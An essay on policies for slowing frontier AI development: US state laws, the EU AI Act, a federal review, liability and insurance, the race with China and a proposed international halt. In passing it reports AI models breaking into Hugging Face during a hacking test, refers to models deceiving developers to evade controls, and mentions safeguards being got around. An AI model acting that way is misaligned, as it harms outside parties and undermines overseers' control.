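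The consortium would also run a contest in which teams operate small clusters under mock agreements. A team could win money by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test the people doing the verification as well as the machines, since the teams would have to decide what counts as proof.

AI companies could contribute chips and engineers without waiting for the consortium. If a company with 100,000 chips lent 1,000 of them to such projects, it would give up 1% of its computing power.

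## Laws that would make caution pay

In his fourth proposal, Brundage asks AI companies to push for laws that strengthen the incentives for safety, security and outside oversight, without waiting for legislators to come to them. Laws are harder to escape than voluntary measures. A company can end an audit it agreed to, leave an industry body or take back the chips it lent to a pilot project as soon as caution becomes too expensive.

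OpenAI's new monitoring takes up about one chip in six, so a rival of the same size that monitors nothing has 20% more computing power left for research. If a law made both companies monitor their models, neither would fall behind. Similarly, experts told Fortune that AI companies want the government involved because it could hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

A law can also deter racing by fining companies more than they expect to gain from it. Legislators have not used penalties this way so far. The main laws on frontier AI punish companies for failing to manage or disclose risks, not for moving too fast.

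| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has the heaviest duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Providers of models above 10^25 training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

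A data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips would pass the European threshold after about three days of training and the American one after about 29.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), they recommended "trust but verify", in which companies would publish how they manage risks and outsiders would check their claims. Brundage and others reviewed the draft. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which is less strict than SB 1047 and follows much of the experts' advice.

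The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Any developer of a frontier model has to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue have further duties:

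- They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It has to cover models they use only internally.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state a confidential summary of the risks from that internal use.
- They must let the employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously.

Much of this writes into law what large companies already claimed to do. Brookings describes this as levelling the playing field. Companies that keep their promises lose little, and competitors can no longer save money by making no promises.

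Under SB 53, California can fine a large company for breaking its own framework, but it cannot forbid a training run or a release. Some frameworks require a company to slow or stop work in certain cases. OpenAI's requires this for systems the company cannot sufficiently safeguard, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* by Chris Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer. SB 53 makes such promises enforceable. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can weaken a framework as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

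The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. In an early dispute in February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

The July break-ins exposed a larger gap in SB 53, which requires companies to report most types of incident only if somebody was hurt or the harm was catastrophic. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test and injured nobody, so OpenAI could probably argue that it had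 nothing to report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists better incident reporting among the things California still needs, along with stronger outside evaluation and a way to deal with AI systems that improve themselves.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds as SB 53 and much of the same wording. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add further reporting rules. Large developers will pay for the office.

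Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The rule resembles a licence but would hardly delay a model, because the statement mostly covers the company's names, addresses and owners, and the new office can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing one.

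Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act were stricter. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. Legislators had already dropped a requirement to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

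Illinois restored that duty in its own law, SB 315, in the summer of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois therefore comes closest of the three states to what Brundage wants. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, because it makes companies disclose their risks but doesn't let the state decide which models are good or bad. None of the three laws limits how fast a company may improve its models, and in September their sponsors had to ask the companies to agree on a pace voluntarily.

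### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. All providers need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and most have to document how the model works. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its provider has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

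Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not it injures anyone.

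Europe's penalties matter far more to a large company than California's. A 3% fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which neither California nor New York can do under its frontier AI law. The EU could therefore delay a dangerous model's release in Europe, and that prospect might make a company more careful during training.

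Slowing automated AI research under the Act would be much harder. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. Under the code, the developer is also the first to judge whether the model's risks are acceptable.

### Washington's secret review

The US government has no comparable law, but in June 2026 it stopped two frontier models within days of their release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, told agencies to develop a voluntary process for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities, in which companies would give the government access up to 30 days before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported "at least 30 days", which would be stricter. The order expressly creates no licensing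 requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers worldwide. Coleman (2026) writes in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that Amazon had reportedly shown officials how to get around the safeguards. Anthropic agreed to strengthen Fable's filters and to work with the government on security, and Fable returned on 1 July. Mythos returned only for a group of US organisations. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners. It opened the model to the public on 9 July.

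After this, a company could hardly treat the review as optional. In October, Lawfare described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. But the arrangement gives companies a poor incentive to be careful, because the government classifies the process and benchmarks for choosing models. Developers cannot aim for a standard they have never seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller AI companies were unhappy too. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

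The review also comes too late to slow work on the next model. Officials asked companies to share models as close to release as possible and excluded open-weight models.

While building its own review, the administration has tried to limit what the states can do. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the government would have to win in court or get Congress to pre-empt, or override, them. California's legislators prepared for this in SB 53, which gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it and lets the state accept incident reports under federal rules that are at least as strict.

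### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its own plan for a federal law, in the same week as Trump's June order. The law would include the requirements that the state laws share, add others, and pre-empt state laws on the same risks. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release. Certified assessors would periodically examine companies and report on their progress towards self-improving AI, their internal use of models and their monitoring.

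On paper, this covers everything Brundage asks for: safety, security and outside oversight. The periodic assessments come closest to his idea of an inspector, because they cover what happens inside the company between releases. The annual audit is weaker, because each company would choose its own auditor and, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the auditor would check compliance with the company's own framework, not whether its public reports were complete.

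CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend improvements, but the developer would decide whether to release it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. As Khan notes, the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment. Anthropic's proposal, made eight days after OpenAI's, is modelled on aviation safety and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Amodei's November outline goes further. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research, which would affect the development of the next one.

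Khan worries most about the order of events. Congress could pre-empt the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for self-improvement or loss of control. In between, companies might have neither state nor federal rules to follow. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until a federal one replaced it.

In June, OpenAI wanted companies to report critical incidents involving models already in use. In September, after its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Lehane wrote that companies should also have to notify the victims of break-ins during development or evaluation. He also called on governments to set common standards for when development should slow or stop. This is close to what Brundage had asked for three weeks earlier, though OpenAI still leaves others to write those standards.

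### Liability and insurance

A law can make companies pay for the harm they cause instead of telling them what precautions to take. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%. It prevents $30 million of expected damage, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would buy it. But if the company had only $500 million to lose, the safeguard would save it just $15 million, and it would do better to take the risk. Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, the ones a slowdown is supposed to prevent, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

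Compulsory insurance can correct part of this. If the company had to insure the full $1 billion, a premium that matched the risk would fall from $50 million to $20 million once the safeguard was in place. The company would then save $30 million by spending $20 million on the safeguard. The insurer would need to know that the safeguard worked, and could find out through an audit. A moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, which is little compared with the $30 million reduction in the premium.

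Audits would also help courts. If an auditor warned a company about a fault and the company did nothing, the report would be strong evidence of negligence. A careful company could use its reports to defend itself. Some companies might avoid audits so that they receive no written warnings, which is a good reason to make audits compulsory.

Insurers don't yet have a history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. The US nuclear industry had a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if one operator's accident costs more than its insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. A shared fund could give AI companies the same incentive. However, the Act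 also caps what operators have to pay, so the public carries the risk of the worst accidents.

Existing law allows some claims. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and alleges that it made deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). If California won, every developer would have to consider the cost of harming outsiders during a test, even where SB 53 did not require a report. But a court may take years to decide, and several generations of models could appear in the meantime.

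### What the companies lobbied for

The companies' record on state laws is mixed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

A 2025 California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter and no other frontier developer on either side. Most of the opposition came from trade groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed it unless it was amended. A company can let its trade group oppose a bill without taking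 a public position itself.

According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and reduced the duties of developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The bill also lost liability provisions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The narrower definition of an incident probably exempted the Hugging Face break-in from reporting.

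Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes separate state rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

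OpenAI now says it has supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. On 9 September, it endorsed four more California bills. Among them, SB 813 would set up a way to approve independent assessors, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. Lehane admits that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and says the recent jump in AI capabilities changed its mind. But by then the legislature had already passed all four, and they were waiting for Newsom's signature. Brundage asks companies to promote laws proactively, and a better test of that would be whether a company defends a strict bill while its trade groups are still trying to weaken it.

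### Incumbents, newcomers and rules that age

Companies that help write the rules may write them to suit themselves. Khan warns that a regulator that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the companies that know the technology best. The pool of experts is also small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI. Their moves show how hard it is to find knowledgeable people with no ties to the industry, though they don't prove that either expert favoured a future employer. Khan wants regulators to publish proposed changes, invite comments and give reasons, so that outsiders can at least see who asked for what. She also suggests that the government could assess the roughly five frontier developers itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private firms.

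The current laws burden small developers less than this objection suggests. Most never train a model with 10^26 operations, and those that do face only light duties in California until their revenue passes $500 million. At that point, a $1 million audit would cost them 0.2% of their revenue. The burden could be greater under a federal law that required audits and tests of any company entering the frontier, which Khan compares to a tollbooth. Lehane wants such a law to apply only to a handful of well-resourced companies. But revenue is an imperfect way to identify them, because a new company with billions from investors and few customers could train the world's strongest model and still escape California's heaviest duties.

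Computing thresholds go out of date as methods improve. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today may take far fewer in a few years, and SB 53 would then no longer cover its developer. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. A company can update its safety framework whenever it trains a new kind of model, while legislators might need a year to change a technical standard.

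From January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend every year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature still has to adopt any changes. A threshold based on what a model can do would go out of date more slowly than one based on computing power, but it would be harder to apply, because a company would have to train and test a model before knowing whether the law covered it.

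## Whether rival states would slow down too

American laws and agreements between American companies don't bind Chinese companies. The usual objection to any brake on AI is therefore that China will take the lead if American companies slow down. President Trump made this objection on 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

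The objection combines four claims:

- Chinese developers are close enough behind to overtake American ones.
- They would not slow down as well.
- They could keep up their pace without American progress to build on.
- Coming second would be worse for the United States than the dangers of racing.

If any one of these is wrong, American companies have room for at least some slowing.

### How close China is

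Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored as high. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

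The gap depends on when one measures it. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Among Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its launch, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its own. Chinese developers have therefore roughly kept up with public American models, and may have gained on them.

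Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This could make the true gap larger, because METR saw Anthropic's progress double most clearly in unreleased models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know even less about those.

The gap is wider in hacking. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Still, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It inferred the weaknesses from fixes that had not yet reached users.

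Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete. It does not compare China with the United States. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, also calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months without anyone slowing down. But Mozilla describes a gap that "resets every release cycle", so the extrapolation probably overstates how quickly they would catch up.

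The claim that China is close behind is largely right. The estimates of its lag range from two to seven months, and even seven months is about the time a company takes to develop one generation of models.

### What a three-month lead buys

Suppose an American leader is three months ahead and drops to half speed, while a Chinese follower keeps its pace. Each month the follower makes a month's progress and the leader half a month's, so the gap shrinks by half a month and the follower catches up in six months. More generally,

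months until the follower catches up = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

with speeds measured as fractions of the leader's old speed.

| Follower's speed | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 months | 13 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 26 months |
| Half | Never | Never |

At half speed, the leader makes three months' progress in the six months before the follower catches up, so the most capable model in the world is then three months behind where it would have been. A gentler slowdown would last longer but delay the frontier no further. At three quarters of its old speed, the leader would stay ahead for 12 months and make nine months' progress, which is also a three-month delay.

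A leader that slows down alone can therefore delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, if the follower keeps its pace. That is much less than Amodei wants. In his September essay, quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Three months might be enough to repair a monitoring system or finish a set of tests, but hardly enough to solve alignment.

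This argument is stronger against a long slowdown by American companies alone than against short delays. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead if the company didn't make up the time later. That estimate also assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's.

### Copying from the leaders

A developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers.

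In early September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, including Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly in AI. Both governments could be right about distillation, since a common industry technique can still break a company's terms for using its model.

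Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from copying. If the leader drops to half speed, the copied half eventually slows too, and the follower's overall speed falls to three quarters. The follower then needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, and the frontier is delayed by six months instead of three. A follower that relied entirely on copying would never overtake the leader.

If American companies slowed down, the effect on Chinese companies would take time to appear, because they could keep learning from models already public. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because the other model can already give those answers. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Chinese companies also do original research, which American companies could learn from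 if they fell behind.

How much rivals can copy depends on the stage at which the leaders slow down. If they delay only public releases, rivals have less to copy, but automated AI research continues. If they slow training and release each model promptly, rivals can copy everything the leaders have.

### Access to chips

The United States has a much larger advantage in chips than in models. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. These figures are based on where the chips are, so China's share leaves out the American-designed chips that Chinese companies have rented in other countries.

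In November 2026, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Amodei had called for a crackdown on remote access in his September essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to stop chip smuggling and to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

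Losing chips slows a developer less than proportionally. In the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, research compute has an exponent of 0.45, so a company that loses half of its research compute but keeps all its researchers keeps about 73% of its speed. It would have to lose almost four fifths of the compute to fall to half speed. But the formula leaves out the compute for training the final model, which the company would also lose.

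Moonshot expects a larger effect. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company thinks the time between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half speed, and an American company could also slow to half speed without losing ground to it. Moonshot's estimate may be too pessimistic, and other Chinese companies may depend less on rented chips. But export controls could plausibly give American companies more time than their present lead does.

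Export controls may also push China to build its own chips sooner. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thinks the Chinese are probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can use access to chips as leverage in negotiations for several years. If China catches up sooner, the United States will lose its main means of slowing China without an agreement.

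The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She said it isn't clear to Beijing what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for limits it could check. Amodei's essay asked for both the restrictions and the cooperation.

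### What China has said

Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay were hostile but did not address the speed of AI development. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The day before, the state-run newspaper Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Headlines changed this to a "Cold War tactic", as in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), and some reports attributed the charge to the Chinese government. The Global Times rarely strays far from official policy, but its editorials are not government statements.

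The editorial's complaint about "containment provisions targeting China" had some basis. Amodei had asked for chip restrictions and written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. His essay set out a plan for keeping China behind, but it also appealed for cooperation and said that pacing AI worldwide requires it, a point that the charge of containment does not answer.

China's proposals are about who takes part in governing AI and who gets to use it. Xi has called for a global governance framework among Global South countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The head of the Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. None of these proposals would limit how fast companies improve their models. The emphasis on open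 models may make a slowdown harder, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi took a first step at their summit in Washington in late September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the countries to tell each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this statement and one from China's State Council, which confirmed both plans in almost the same words but wrote "AI" instead. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

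On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

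The US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The clearest one concerns weapons. Bessent said afterwards that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but a moment later he spoke only of major military actions, which is much narrower. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

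At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Other American politicians disagree with him, including Kamala Harris, who has called for federal oversight and international agreements, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026).

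On the public record, the American president has rejected slowing down more openly than the Chinese government has. That is weak evidence that China would slow down, because China can talk about coordination without committing to anything, and a country in second place gains if the leader hesitates. A joint slowdown that kept China three months behind might appeal to it much less. There is also little evidence that China would refuse. Washington has not publicly offered China a joint limit on training or on automated research, so nobody knows what China would want in return. China's response to an offer with specific limits and inspections would reveal more than another exchange of statements.

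John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side expects its rival to hold back too. Cooperation in an assurance game depends on the same condition, but here the players are governments, which trust each other less than the companies do.

### Is second place worse than the danger?

Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, which implies that second place is close to total defeat. Amodei also fears a Chinese lead, but thinks a race without brakes could end in disaster for everyone. If people lost control of an AI system, its developer's nationality would make little difference.

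A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let a safe American lead be worth 1 to the United States and a disaster 0. Suppose racing would secure the lead but carries a 20% risk of disaster, so that it is worth 0.8 on average. A slowdown reduces the risk to 10% but gives China an even chance of taking the lead. If a safe Chinese lead is worth v, the slowdown is worth

0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v)

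The slowdown is worth more than racing, which is worth 0.8, if v, the value of second place relative to first, is above 0.78. The United States would have to regard second place as nearly as good as first, and few American politicians do. If racing carried a 50% risk, the slowdown would be better for any v above 0.11, even though second place would then be very bad. Someone who considers human extinction far worse than any political defeat would accept a slowdown at much lower risks than these.

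People who agree about China can therefore disagree about slowing down because they disagree about AI. The calculation also assumes that a Chinese lead would be as safe as an American one after a slowdown. If a Chinese developer took the lead and skipped precautions, the United States would have given up its position for very little added safety.

The objection also assumes both that a rival could catch up quickly and that falling behind would be disastrous, and these assumptions are hard to reconcile. If a follower can catch up within months, the United States probably could too, and second place would be a temporary embarrassment. Second place is much worse if a lead can become permanent, which automated AI research might allow. A developer whose models speed up its own research might turn a lead of a few months at the right moment into a permanent one. But that developer would also have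 the least time to check whether its models were safe. The fear of losing the race and the fear of losing control therefore both come largely from the prospect of AI speeding up AI research.

### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out what a joint halt could look like. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Their proposal goes far beyond pacing and would stop progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades.

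The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an executive council. Other powerful countries could join the council later, and as many countries as possible would join the agreement. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

The limits depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
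| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |

A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would reach the agreement's upper limit on training operations in about seven hours. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, so no company could train another model with that many. People could still use existing models, and the agreement would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

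Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days but need almost five years to perform 10^24.

The paper also calls for restrictions on research, probably its most controversial proposal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of computing operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 chips three years from now could do what 432 do today. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it saved about two years' worth of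 progress. The agreement would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the inspections. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

Inspectors would have physical access to chips at first, and less intrusive verification technology could later replace some of their visits. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The paper compares this to past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements, which suggests that sabotage or military force would be possible.

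Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement has drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that racing is worse on this last point, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also accept that the political will for an agreement does not exist, and propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures.

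The draft is also partly out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt to begin before AI could substantially automate AI research, because after that, inspectors would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues considered controls on use more invasive, and the draft concentrates on training. OpenAI's agents already complete many research tasks without help, so a halt that began now would need at least some of the controls that the draft tried to avoid.

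### Two countries or all of them

The United States and China could begin without waiting for other countries. They have about 82% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 and most of the leading developers. Two governments can also negotiate faster than a hundred, and each cares mainly about what the other does.

How long a deal between the United States and China could hold depends on how far behind the next country is, just as how long the United States could slow down alone depends on how far behind China is. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. That is enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but too short for a halt of decades. Supporters of pacing can therefore reasonably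 see a two-country deal as a sufficient start, while supporters of a long halt need other countries to join before the time runs out.

Open-weight models could shorten that time. If Chinese or American companies continued to publish models close to the frontier, developers elsewhere could start from those instead of building their own, and would be months rather than years behind. A deal between the two countries would have to cover publishing weights as well as training models. China would then have to give up part of the open-source policy Xi has promoted.

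Even without open weights, the two governments would eventually need other countries to cooperate. Some data centres they care about are in third countries, which is why Washington wrote the November rule on remote access. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow if the two powers agree, because the two are influential and because members could get security and access to AI. Countries with little AI of their own would give up less by joining, though they might resent rules that two governments had written for everyone.

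The British government is trying to include more countries from the start. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill.

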